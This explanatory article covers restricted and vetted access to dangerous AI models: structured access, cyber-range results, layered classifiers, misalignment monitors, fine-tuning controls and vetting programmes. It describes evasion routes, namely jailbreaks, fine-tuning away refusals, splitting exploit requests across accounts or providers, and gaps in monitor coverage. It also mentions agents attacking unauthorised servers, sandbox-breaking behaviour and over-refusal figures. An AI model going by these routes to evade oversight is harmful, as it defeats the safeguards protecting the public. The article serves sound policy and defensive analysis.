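# Restricted access to dangerous AI models and proof of minimal risk before release

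## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

Restricted access is a proposal in AI governance for models that could help someone cause mass harm. People would use such a model only through a service its developer controls, and the developer would have to show that the model carries minimal risk of catastrophic harm before releasing it, especially before publishing the files that let anyone run a copy. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), a survey for general readers from the US non-profit Center for AI Safety, outlines both requirements in one paragraph under the heading "Restricted access".

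That paragraph is in their chapter on malicious use, alongside advice on biosecurity, misuse detection and legal liability. It proposes four measures. The first is structured access, which lets people use a model through an interaction the developer controls, without giving them what they would need to copy or alter it. Hendrycks and colleagues have cloud services in mind. The second is know-your-customer screening, an identity check like the one a bank runs on a new client, before anyone is given access. The third is control of the computers themselves, through export controls and limits in the hardware or its firmware (the low-level software that runs a chip). The fourth would put the burden of proof on developers, who "should be required to show that their AIs pose minimal risk of catastrophic harm" before open-sourcing them.

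Cloud access is described as "one way" to reduce the danger and hardware controls as something that "could" help, while proof of minimal risk is the only measure the paragraph presents as compulsory. Under the 2023 wording, that requirement applies only to open-sourcing, so a company that sells a model through the cloud would not have to provide this proof. The fuller proposal calls for some proof before any release. The paragraph doesn't specify how small a risk must be to count as minimal, or who checks.

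The recommendation does not permit developers to "withhold useful and non-dangerous information from the public", such as information about training data that outsiders need to examine bias or copyright. This limit matters because a company may have commercial reasons for secrecy that look much like safety reasons from outside. Hendrycks and colleagues have a larger worry, raised elsewhere in the chapter, that governments afraid of misuse might keep AI in the hands of a trusted minority, an overcorrection that could end in an entrenched totalitarian regime. Ideally, they say, extremely dangerous systems would either not exist or be controlled by a democratically accountable body. The paragraph on restricted access does not provide for such a body, so by default the developer decides who gets access.

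The first argument for compulsory rules is that a single developer can put everyone at risk, even if most developers are careful. Suppose several research groups could each publish a model with strong biological skills, and all but one judge it too risky. If that one group publishes, everyone faces the consequences. The second argument is that AI will let more people create new pathogens. The proposal cites an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and equipment to do so, and predicts that AI assistants will increase both the number of people with the skills and the risk by orders of magnitude. This argument is weaker because it assumes that missing know-how is what holds would-be attackers back, and that the share of people with bad intentions stays the same as the pool grows.

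### The vocabulary

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts to improve the model's performance. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model without asking permission. An API (application programming interface) lets people use the model without having the weights. Their software sends an input to the developer's machines, which run the model and send back only the output.

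Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data, usually to fit it to a particular job. A developer can offer fine-tuning through an API and monitor how customers use it. Someone with their own copy of the weights can fine-tune the model unobserved, and can train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. A jailbreak gets past the same refusals with a trick in the input and leaves the weights unchanged. The UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes a "universal jailbreak" as a general way of getting round a model's safety rules. A developer that hosts its model can try to block a jailbreak once it learns of one.

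A dual-use capability is one that can be used for good or harm. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a 2022 case in which researchers took an AI system for designing medicines, which penalized toxic molecules, and reversed the scoring so that it rewarded toxicity. Within six hours it had produced 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents, including the nerve agent VX and new molecules that may be deadlier. These were computer designs, and a chemical weapon would still have to be made and dispersed, but the case shows how small the change from a helpful use to a harmful one may be. The researchers also needed access to the system's internals to change what it rewarded, and a controlled interface does not have to allow that.

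Catastrophic harm is the vaguest of these terms. In the 2023 survey it covers events with devastating consequences for vast numbers of people, and existential risk is the extreme case, a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover. The survey sets no figure. Its examples include the 1995 nerve-agent attack on the Tokyo subway, which killed 13 people and seriously injured 5,800, and a fictional engineered virus that kills millions. Anyone writing the idea into a rule has to choose a threshold somewhere in that range or list the outcomes that count.

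### From internal use to published weights

Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* says a developer can keep a model private, let people use it through an API, or let anyone download it. If the model stays private, outside researchers can't study its faults and nobody outside gets its benefits. The second option has since taken several forms. A developer can open a model to a few named organisations, offer the public a version that refuses risky requests, or give a less restricted version to users whose identity and purpose it has checked, which is called vetted access.

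One model can occupy several of these positions at once. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September 2026, and said paying ChatGPT users and API customers would get access within days. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better* says the version for the general public helps with defensive work such as reviewing code for security flaws, but refuses to write working demonstrations of an attack. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that OpenAI requires extra vetting before it grants wider access to the cybersecurity functions of the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

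Up to this point on the scale, the developer can still reverse its decision. Every request passes through its machines, so it can watch for abuse, cut off a customer, tighten the safeguards or take the model down. Shevlane connects this with the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that by the time a technology's effects are clear, it is often too late to reverse them. Hosting a model gives the developer time to learn about its effects while it can still restrict or withdraw access.

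Open-weight release, the publication of the trained parameters, ends that period. The files are easy to copy exactly and work offline, and the developer cannot know how many copies exist. Removing the original download leaves those copies in place, and releasing a safer version does not replace them. The developer's external filters stay on its own servers, and fine-tuning can remove the refusals trained into the weights. A leak or theft of the weights has the same effect. In a fictional scenario by Hendrycks and colleagues, a company shares a biology model only with approved researchers, and within weeks the whole model is on the internet.

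The same weights can also become more capable when they are given a larger computing budget or better software. A developer that publishes the weights is therefore answering for what other people later get the model to do, as well as for what its own tests found. Most models are not dangerous, and publishing another adds little risk where an equally capable one is already free to download. But publication cannot be undone, while a hosted model can still be published later, so the proposal asks for the strongest proof before the weights are published.

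### What makes a model dangerous in practice

Developers sort their models into capability levels that they define in advance and tie to safeguards. The relevant levels in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are High and, above it, Critical. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI's Astra becomes its first AI model with critical hacking abilities*, a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can either independently produce working attacks on previously unknown flaws across many well-protected real systems, or plan and carry out a whole attack on a hard target given only a high-level goal. GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at that level. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an assessment in which OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and High in AI self-improvement. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls its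 levels for chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and CB-2, and reserves CB-2 for novel weapons.

A level describes what a model can do without safeguards. It does not determine whether a company may sell the model, and OpenAI sold both Astra models with safeguards added. Applying a level also takes judgement, especially about what counts as a hardened target. OpenAI cited expert-led tests in which GPT-6 Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and turned them into a working attack. The security firm Irregular also found that the model could endanger real systems, but its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the abilities it observed did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

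The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, that a model must attack from beginning to end without human help. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network and takes 32 steps, from the first reconnaissance to control of everything. AISI estimates that human experts would need about 20 hours to finish it, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI found that it completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

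OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came second, with 2 completions in 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. By May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 3 in 10 for GPT-5.5 and 6 in 10 for a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a later saved version of the same model). With only ten attempts each, the difference between 3 and 6 could be partly luck. But the newer checkpoint also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. A model can therefore become more capable while keeping its name, which is a problem for any rule that requires only one examination.

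Both of those ranges had weak defences, and their builders had planted a route through them. AISI then spent five months on a harder one, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. It has three separate administrative zones, automated protection on its machines and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models solved it in every completed run and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the median time and cost at 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, so the five hours given in some headlines must have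 been an unusually quick run.

Nobody was defending the test network, one of the standard Windows protections was off, and a badly configured router let the models reach internal services from the start, although they had no login details. The result is therefore better evidence about moving through a network than about breaking into one. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI calling its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", and a larger computing budget or a skilled human operator might well have improved them. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre denied that the test proves AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own.

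AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests, so a hosted model's score measures what someone could do with it after defeating every safeguard. For a model with published weights, the score is much closer to what anyone with the hardware could do. Open-weight models may reach similar scores soon. In July, AISI found that two leading ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. AISI cautioned that this does not predict whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps. Help Net Security reports that Haigh, working from a lag of four to six months, expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027.

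Access controls at one company would not restrict access to a comparable model that another company has given away. Whether the 2023 recommendation can work therefore depends on how controlled access operates and how much it prevents, what evidence would count as proof of minimal risk, and who could hold every developer to either requirement.

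## How a controlled interface works

### Lending the tool and keeping the file

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, bases his concept on the fact that a trained model is both information and a tool. Its weights are a file of numbers that people can copy, and a suitable computer can run them to write the conclusion of an essay or sort social media posts by their politics. A developer can therefore hand over the file, or keep it and let people use the model. Shevlane compares the second option to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

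In his definition of structured access, a developer uses technical and often bureaucratic means to control how users interact with an AI system. The controls must prevent users both from doing harm with the system, on purpose or by accident, and from getting around these controls by altering the system or building another version of it. Laboratories that print DNA to order already work this way. They screen each order and send the customer the DNA, but keep the machine.

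Use controls are limits on who may use the model and for what. Shevlane calls them software-level when the developer builds them into the AI system, for example by leaving dangerous material out of the training data or adding a filter that checks the output. He calls them procedural when they are part of the process people go through to get access. To prevent a language model from being used for medical diagnosis, a developer could remove medical text from its training data or refuse customers who want it for diagnosis. Removing the text takes the knowledge away from every user, including a novelist writing a hospital scene. Refusing customers is more selective, but the developer has to find out what they want the model for.

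Modification and reproduction controls help prevent users from bypassing the use controls. A user who has the published weights can fine-tune them, and one who also has the training code can rerun it without the penalty for unsafe behaviour. An approved user can also pass a copy to someone the developer turned down. Developers can guard against these risks by keeping the weights and training code private and protecting the servers from theft. Even when a model is hosted, a customer can collect its answers and train a new model on them, which is known as model stealing. A quota on queries slows this down.

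### Where the definition stops

Advice on publishing AI research used to focus on selective disclosure, which means publishing some information and withholding the rest. Shevlane thinks this works for facts, such as medical records, where a person can share one result and keep another private, but works badly for software. Software is know-how with many uses, and he thinks no amount a developer could share would allow only the good ones.

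Staged release means publishing a technology in steps, usually with weaker versions first, so that people can study each one before the next appears. The weights may be public by the final step, whereas structured access lasts for as long as people use the model. A developer can combine the two, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra.

Structured transparency is closely related to structured access. It sets rules about who may know what, when, and what they may do with the knowledge. The standard example is a sniffer dog, which signals that a bag contains explosives and reveals nothing else about the contents. Structured access also governs what a person can do with the system. The two overlap when a developer runs an outside researcher's analysis on a private model and sends back only the results.

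Shevlane applies his definition to several early models, including OpenAI's text generator GPT-2. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in a range of sizes and at first released only the smaller ones, believing they would write less convincing fake news. Shevlane classes this as selective disclosure. The smaller models were worse at almost everything, so withholding the larger ones limited harmless uses as well as harmful ones, and people could modify the copies they downloaded.

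DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft researchers, was not released through a controlled interface either. The researchers worried that its replies were often offensive, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Anyone who found a substitute for that code online could use the model without restriction. Shevlane says people determined enough to find the code might be more responsible on average, but he calls this a very imprecise way to control use.

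GPT-3 is an example of structured access. Approved users reached it through a web page or an API and never received the model's weights. OpenAI considered some proposed uses generally safe, such as picking keywords out of a passage. It banned others, such as spam, and judged some case by case, such as writing social media posts. OpenAI could enforce these rules because it hosted the model.

A local copy with encrypted weights counts as structured access, though a weak form, because it limits who can use the model and makes the model hard to alter. Researchers have trained models that perform well only when the user supplies a secret key, which the developer can store in trusted hardware. The encrypted weights also resist fine-tuning. However, the developer cannot watch what the user does and can withdraw access only if the licence expires, and an attacker can work on the copy undisturbed.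 Shevlane expects developers to need local copies mainly where a connection is unreliable, as in self-driving cars, and prefers hosting everywhere else.

### One request, from login to suspension

Suppose a client hires a freelance security tester to test a server, and she asks GPT-6 Astra for a working exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to break into a system. A criminal could send the same words. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes most of the checks her request would go through, and Anthropic's guides for programmers describe others.

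Before she types anything, OpenAI knows which account she is using and what she has used it for. If it has rated the account as higher risk, it can apply a stricter refusal setting, under which Astra refuses most of the dual-use security work it would normally do. If OpenAI has checked her identity and purpose, she may get a less restricted version. At this point, only the account can distinguish the tester from the criminal, because their words are identical. But the account contains no information about the new request, and its history is misleading if someone has taken over a trusted user's account, which OpenAI includes in its threat model.

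The tester may not be OpenAI's direct customer. Many people reach a model through an app another company has built on the API, and the model's developer may see thousands of users as one busy account. The company that built the app knows more about these users. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* advises such companies to screen messages with a small, cheap model before they reach the main one, and to slow down or ban people who keep trying to get round the rules. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* also suggests limiting users to a fixed set of prompts or documents. Shevlane reports that OpenAI likewise wanted to avoid open-ended chatbots built on GPT-3, but would probably have accepted one that answered only mathematics questions.

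App companies can label each user's traffic with an identifier, which lets OpenAI act against one user without cutting off the whole app. Anthropic also accepts identifiers and asks companies to scramble them first so that they do not reveal who the user is. Anthropic does not require them, so it may be unable to tell one user of an app from another.

Next, a classifier checks the message. Classifiers are models, usually small ones, that sort text into categories. OpenAI runs a fast one on all conversations, only to determine whether they concern biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. The tester's message clearly does, so it goes to a slower model trained to reason about the company's safety rules. This saves money because most conversations never need the slower model. But the wording of a request can hide its purpose, and checking only the request does not reveal what the answer will contain.

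Anthropic's classifiers can stop a request before the model writes anything. The customer's software then receives an ordinary reply marked as a refusal, usually with a category. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists categories for cyber harm, biological harm and other harms. It also lists requests that could help build a competing AI model, which Anthropic's commercial terms restrict, and requests for Claude to write out its internal reasoning. The rule on reasoning may make the model harder to copy, since records of how a model reasons would help someone train an imitation. The classifiers therefore protect both the public and Anthropic's business, and an outsider may struggle to tell which purpose a given restriction serves.

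If the request gets through, the model can still refuse it. Training builds this behavior into the weights, so it works even where no outside filter is running. The model can also use the whole conversation, while a quick topic check does not. But the same network that decides whether to refuse would also write the exploit, so a jailbreak that changes how it interprets the situation can make it comply and answer capably. For biology, OpenAI trains the refusals separately from the classifiers, so that one trick is less likely to defeat both.

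Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* distinguishes a classifier block from a refusal by the model itself. Because the two are separate, a developer can leave a classifier off a product without retraining the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* states that Fable 5 has these classifiers and Mythos 5 does not. Anthropic also has milder options than refusal. According to its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), if a classifier suspects that a user wants spam or malware, the company can add instructions to the system prompt, the standing directions a model receives along with the user's message.

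More checks run while Astra is writing its answer. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI runs classifiers on Astra's activations, the numbers that pass between the layers of the network. If the classifiers find a pattern that suggests harmful text is coming, the service pauses the answer while a separate check decides whether to block or resume it. This can catch a request whose wording looked innocent, but it requires access to the model's internals, and OpenAI has to train new classifiers for each model. The slower safety model also compares the answer with a list of threats and blocks it if it is high-risk. For people outside the vetted programme, the blocked material includes large-scale automated searches for security flaws and exploits that chain several flaws together.

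Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes classifiers that stop an answer partway through, after some of the text has reached the customer. Anthropic tells customers to treat this text as incomplete and discard it, but an attacker has good reason to keep it.

Astra can also work as an agent, using tools to act on other systems, so it can cause harm regardless of what the user intends. For example, a tester might have permission to attack one server, and the model might go on to attack another. OpenAI therefore runs a misalignment monitor, which examines the model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. The monitor can pause or end a conversation, but it does not approve each action beforehand, so harm can happen before it intervenes. Coverage also depends on how the customer connects. OpenAI does not run the monitor on its Chat Completions API,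 where Astra cannot reason and use tools at the same time. On the newer Responses API, some requests are not linked to earlier ones, so the monitor can raise an alert but cannot follow the whole sequence or automatically pause it.

All of these checks can miss an attacker who breaks the exploit into a dozen harmless-looking questions and asks them over several weeks from several accounts. OpenAI names this risk in its threat model. Detecting such an attack requires records that cover more than one conversation. Anthropic uses hierarchical summarisation, in which a model summarises each interaction and then analyses the summaries together. This can expose an automated influence operation in which no single message breaks a rule. Anthropic's investigators also look for sudden jumps in an account's activity, compare their findings with outside reports and watch hacker forums. Later review uses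 the widest range of evidence of any layer, but it often happens after the user has received the answers.

When an account passes a risk threshold, OpenAI may send it for deeper automated review and sometimes human review. It can then add monitoring, apply stricter blocking, invite the user to apply for vetted access, remove the most advanced biology or cyber functions, or suspend or ban the account. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" and accepts that it will flag some useful defensive work. For example, it might flag an honest tester who asks for exploits every week as part of her job.

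### Changing the model without holding it

Some customers want to change a model as well as use it. Shevlane thought a host could allow this without giving them direct access to the weights, with the developer vetting each proposed change. Supervised fine-tuning through an API comes close to this. A customer uploads a file of example prompts, each paired with the answer the model should give. The developer's machines then adjust the weights until the model produces similar answers. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of ten examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100. The customer can then call the new model by name through the API, while its weights stay on the developer's machines.

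The developer can inspect both the data submitted for fine-tuning and the model that results. Microsoft, which offers fine-tuning through its own cloud, first screens the training data and stops the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity. It then tests the finished model before the customer can use it. OpenAI tests the finished model in 13 categories and blocks it if too many answers fail in any one of them. Screening can catch openly harmful data, while testing can reveal changes in the model that nobody would have predicted from the data. Neither guarantees much about how the model will behave on inputs that the tests leave out.

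OpenAI's categories are also poorly matched to catastrophic harm. They include hate, sexual content, self-harm and violence, but none is specific to biological weapons or hacking. The nearest is "illicit", which covers instructions for illegal acts, with shoplifting as the example. The tests can also produce false alarms. In the forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that data that had passed the checks later failed them, with every setting unchanged. A reply said OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent a recurrence.

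The same guide explains how to collect a large model's answers and train a smaller one on them, which is much the same technique as model stealing. OpenAI can recommend it here because both models stay on its platform, under its rules.

OpenAI is now closing its fine-tuning service. It shut out organisations new to fine-tuning on 7 May 2026, and on 2 July it stopped new jobs for organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start training jobs until 6 January 2027, and their tuned models will run until OpenAI retires the base models. For supervised fine-tuning, OpenAI lists only three versions of GPT-4.1, dated April 2025, so customers cannot use this method to alter a model like Astra. Shevlane hoped that letting users modify models through a controlled interface would recover some of the benefits of open source, but OpenAI is allowing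 less of this as its models grow more capable.

### When another company sells the model

When a developer stops offering a feature, customers may not lose access to it, because other companies may sell the same model. Microsoft told customers that from April 2026 it would be the only provider of fine-tuning for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, two older OpenAI models, so customers who could no longer tune them at OpenAI could still do so in Microsoft's cloud.

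Resale also changes who can read users' prompts and the model's answers. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to many companies' models through Bedrock. An older version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* described automated classifiers that checked for violations of AWS's rules or the model developer's, with no human review. Prompts and answers stayed with AWS. Businesses liked this arrangement, but a developer whose model was sold through Bedrock could not investigate suspicious use itself.

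Anthropic changed the terms in June 2026. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that anyone who wanted to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 on Bedrock had to let AWS send prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and could have people review them. According to the June edition of AWS's *Data retention*, the models were unavailable to customers who had not agreed. Securosis' *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock* objected that AWS had given up its neutral position between customer and developer and become a "passthrough".

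AWS has since replaced this arrangement and now calls provider data sharing a legacy mode. Under the current mode, which a later edition of AWS's *Data retention* describes, AWS's own staff carry out any human review that a developer requires, and the developer never receives the content. The current edition of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that AWS keeps all Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 traffic for up to 30 days so that automated systems can search it for abuse, and that AWS staff may read what those systems flag. Eligible firms are exempt from storage until 31 December 2026.

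Some controls still apply when another company resells the model. AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)* covers refusals by Fable 5 on Bedrock, so the model refuses some requests there too. Reviewing conversations afterwards is harder when they are split between companies. If an attacker asks half of a set of questions through Anthropic and the other half through Bedrock, each company has only half the evidence, which may not look suspicious. The companies could share warnings about accounts without sharing conversations, but they would have to recognise the same person on both services. If the reseller runs the model on its own hardware, someone could also steal the weights from its servers.

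### Refusals, privacy and expense

Wrongful refusals are the drawback that users notice most. Anthropic warns that harmless work in cybersecurity, the life sciences and machine learning can trigger its classifiers. On OpenAI's own test of harmless biology requests, Astra scored 0.978 for avoiding needless refusals, slightly below the 0.989 of the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The outside tester SecureBio found a larger drop when it ran the models with safeguards on. Astra allowed 95.3% of benign requests, compared with 99% for Sol. Astra also refused more of the requests it was supposed to refuse, which may partly explain the increase in needless refusals.

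The security tester fares far worse. With ordinary safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of OpenAI's tasks that required writing an exploit to prove a flaw was real, compared with 92% for the version offered to vetted defenders. OpenAI's main answer to this problem is vetted access, which helps only people who pass the vetting.

Anthropic also lets customers send a refused request to another Claude model, automatically if they wish. It sets safeguards according to what each model can do, so a less capable model may be allowed to answer a request that a stronger one may not. This works for easy tasks but does little for someone who needed the stronger model. To discourage people from probing its defences in bulk, Anthropic charges for some requests that it refuses before any output, but only in categories where it has measured few false alarms. Those categories include biology but not cybersecurity,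 which suggests that the cyber classifier still blocks a good deal of legitimate work.

Privacy is harder to reconcile with control, because conversations can only be reviewed later if someone keeps them. Shevlane argues that monitoring can respect privacy, and some methods do reduce how much people have to read. For example, Anthropic has a tool that groups conversations into broad topics, so staff can study patterns of use without reading individual chats. But to investigate a suspected attacker, a person or a program eventually has to examine what that customer wrote.

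Businesses with trade secrets or patient records often ask for zero data retention, a promise that the provider will not store their prompts and answers. OpenAI says its misalignment monitor works under zero data retention and therefore cannot always explain in detail why it stopped a conversation. AWS plans to let eligible firms hold their own encryption keys and choose where their data is stored once the exemption from 30-day storage ends. Those measures would give customers more control over the records, but their data would still be stored.

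A controlled interface also takes a lot of computing to run and test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that monitoring all of Astra's tool use for misalignment came "with significant compute cost". Anthropic's classifiers have to process trillions of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated search for jailbreaks in Astra used 200,000 hours of computing on chips equivalent to Nvidia's A100, or almost 23 years on a single chip. That estimate excludes the computing used by the models that carried out the attacks.

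Large companies can spread these costs over millions of customers, but a university laboratory usually cannot. If it has built a model with dangerous abilities, its only realistic choices may be to publish the weights or share nothing. Shevlane proposes a shared hosting body, similar to GitHub, the website where programmers publish code. The body would run models for many developers, employ experts to decide which abilities each kind of user should have, apply the same standards to all of them and check that users complied.

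Bedrock already does part of what Shevlane's proposed body would do, since it hosts many developers' models and checks how people use them. But AWS earns money from access, and the developers still set many of the conditions. The proposed body would set the conditions itself, with outside advice. It would also put many dangerous models behind one set of defences, so a single break-in could expose all of them. Someone else would have to pay for it, because the small developers it is meant to serve cannot afford the infrastructure.

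## Who gets access and who decides

Under vetted access, a developer reserves a model, or a less restricted version of it, for users whose identity and purpose someone has checked. Everyone else gets the public version or nothing. This gives a freelance security tester a way to persuade the developer that her work is genuine, which is her best remedy when a classifier blocks her request for an exploit. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both ran such programmes for cybersecurity, and by July the White House was reportedly choosing some of the members.

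### What a check can establish

Under OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), wider access depends on the company knowing more about who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether they have permission. Identity is the easiest of these to check. Applicants to Anthropic's programme show a passport or other photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, according to its applicant guide, *Cyber Verification Program*. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number, and applies from its own email domain if it has one, which lets Anthropic link the applicant to an employer.

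Anthropic can also check an applicant's past work. A penetration-testing firm, which clients pay to find weak points by attacking their systems, can show an accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software flaws. Anthropic prefers registries it can consult itself, and a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. It may also have a record of how an existing customer has used its models.

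The developer relies mostly on the applicant's word about why they want access. Applicants describe what their team does and how it will use Claude. In-house red teams, employees who attack their own company's systems to test them, also confirm that someone with authority over a system approves each test beforehand. Anthropic can compare these statements with the firm's public record, but once the work starts, it cannot tell who owns a server from a prompt that names it.

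No document can prove an applicant's intent. A tester can have a genuine passport and employer and still sell what she finds. She may also be honest when she applies and turn against her employer a year later. Some evidence is ambiguous, such as a certificate in offensive security, which shows both a legitimate career and the skill to do damage.

A patient state agency could probably meet the requirements for a smaller testing firm. These requirements include a business registration at least a year old, public information about the firm's services, two certified testers, and a redacted report or client reference. Vetting slows such an attacker and gives the developer a name to investigate, but it should deter casual criminals far more than a government's hackers.

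The check also doesn't help if someone else takes over the account. OpenAI required individuals using its most permissive cyber models to turn on stronger account protection from 1 June 2026, and its eligibility checks for individuals now include hardware security keys, which are physical devices used to log in. Anthropic has organisations replace their API keys at least every seven days. For its higher tiers, it also expects organisations to run background checks on staff and use devices they control. But organisations attest to these measures themselves, so a dishonest firm could claim protections it doesn't have.

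### Members chosen by hand

Anthropic's first large restricted-access programme, described in *Project Glasswing* (published 7 April 2026), gave Claude Mythos Preview to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic did not plan to release the model to the public. Members were to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source code, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits for the work.

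On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing. They are based in more than 15 countries, and many work in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that they were selected because a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A water company may have great need of the model by this measure and still employ careless staff, so Anthropic also made new members meet security requirements before they got the model.

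Partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source code found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these were critical or high severity. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that the partner figures come from a survey of a limited number of members, and that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. Even the lower count is good evidence that the model helped defenders, but it does not show how many of the same flaws a weaker public model would have found.

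### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic said in its June announcement that it did not have safeguards robust enough to offer Mythos-level abilities to everyone, and that it knew of no other developer that did. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public and offered the less restricted Mythos 5 to organisations already using Mythos Preview. It was able to do this partly because it accepted that Fable 5 would block too much. Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, said in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) that the company was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate security work would go to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

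The current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, so a vetted customer gets fewer restrictions but not a more intelligent model. Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, so the public loses little outside the restricted subjects. It loses a lot within them, because Fable blocks penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research and passes those requests to older Opus models, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

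Better filters reduce the number of people who need vetting. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and it says the safeguards are as robust as before. If that holds up outside the company's own tests, many honest users who would have had to apply for access can now work without proving their identity.

Anthropic also lets some customers use Mythos without full access, which is close to Shevlane's idea of a keycard that opens only certain rooms. Companies with an enterprise contract can run Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws, even if they are outside the verification programme. They get a list of bugs to fix, and have much less freedom to direct the model than in an open conversation.

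### Applying for a tier

OpenAI started with a broader programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. In May 2026 it offered verified defenders a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals, and limited a preview of another model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

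OpenAI demonstrated how the versions differ with a published flaw in React, a set of tools for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write a working exploit and offered harmless alternatives, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions of React. The version for verified defenders wrote the exploit but refused the next request, which was to attack a live web address. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote that attack and ran it successfully on a local test service. Each step required more trust in the user, because the model could not independently verify that the address belonged to the person asking.

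Both companies now sort applicants into tiers. OpenAI calls its programme Daybreak. In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with an older scheme for security teams, as it announced in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The main terms in late 2026 were as follows.

| Tier | Who may apply | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, checking whether a flaw is real |
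| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations that do offensive testing | Authorised penetration tests and exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test critical systems such as power grids | High-risk tests that the tier below still blocks |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and adult individuals | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and some older models |
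| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations only | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber |

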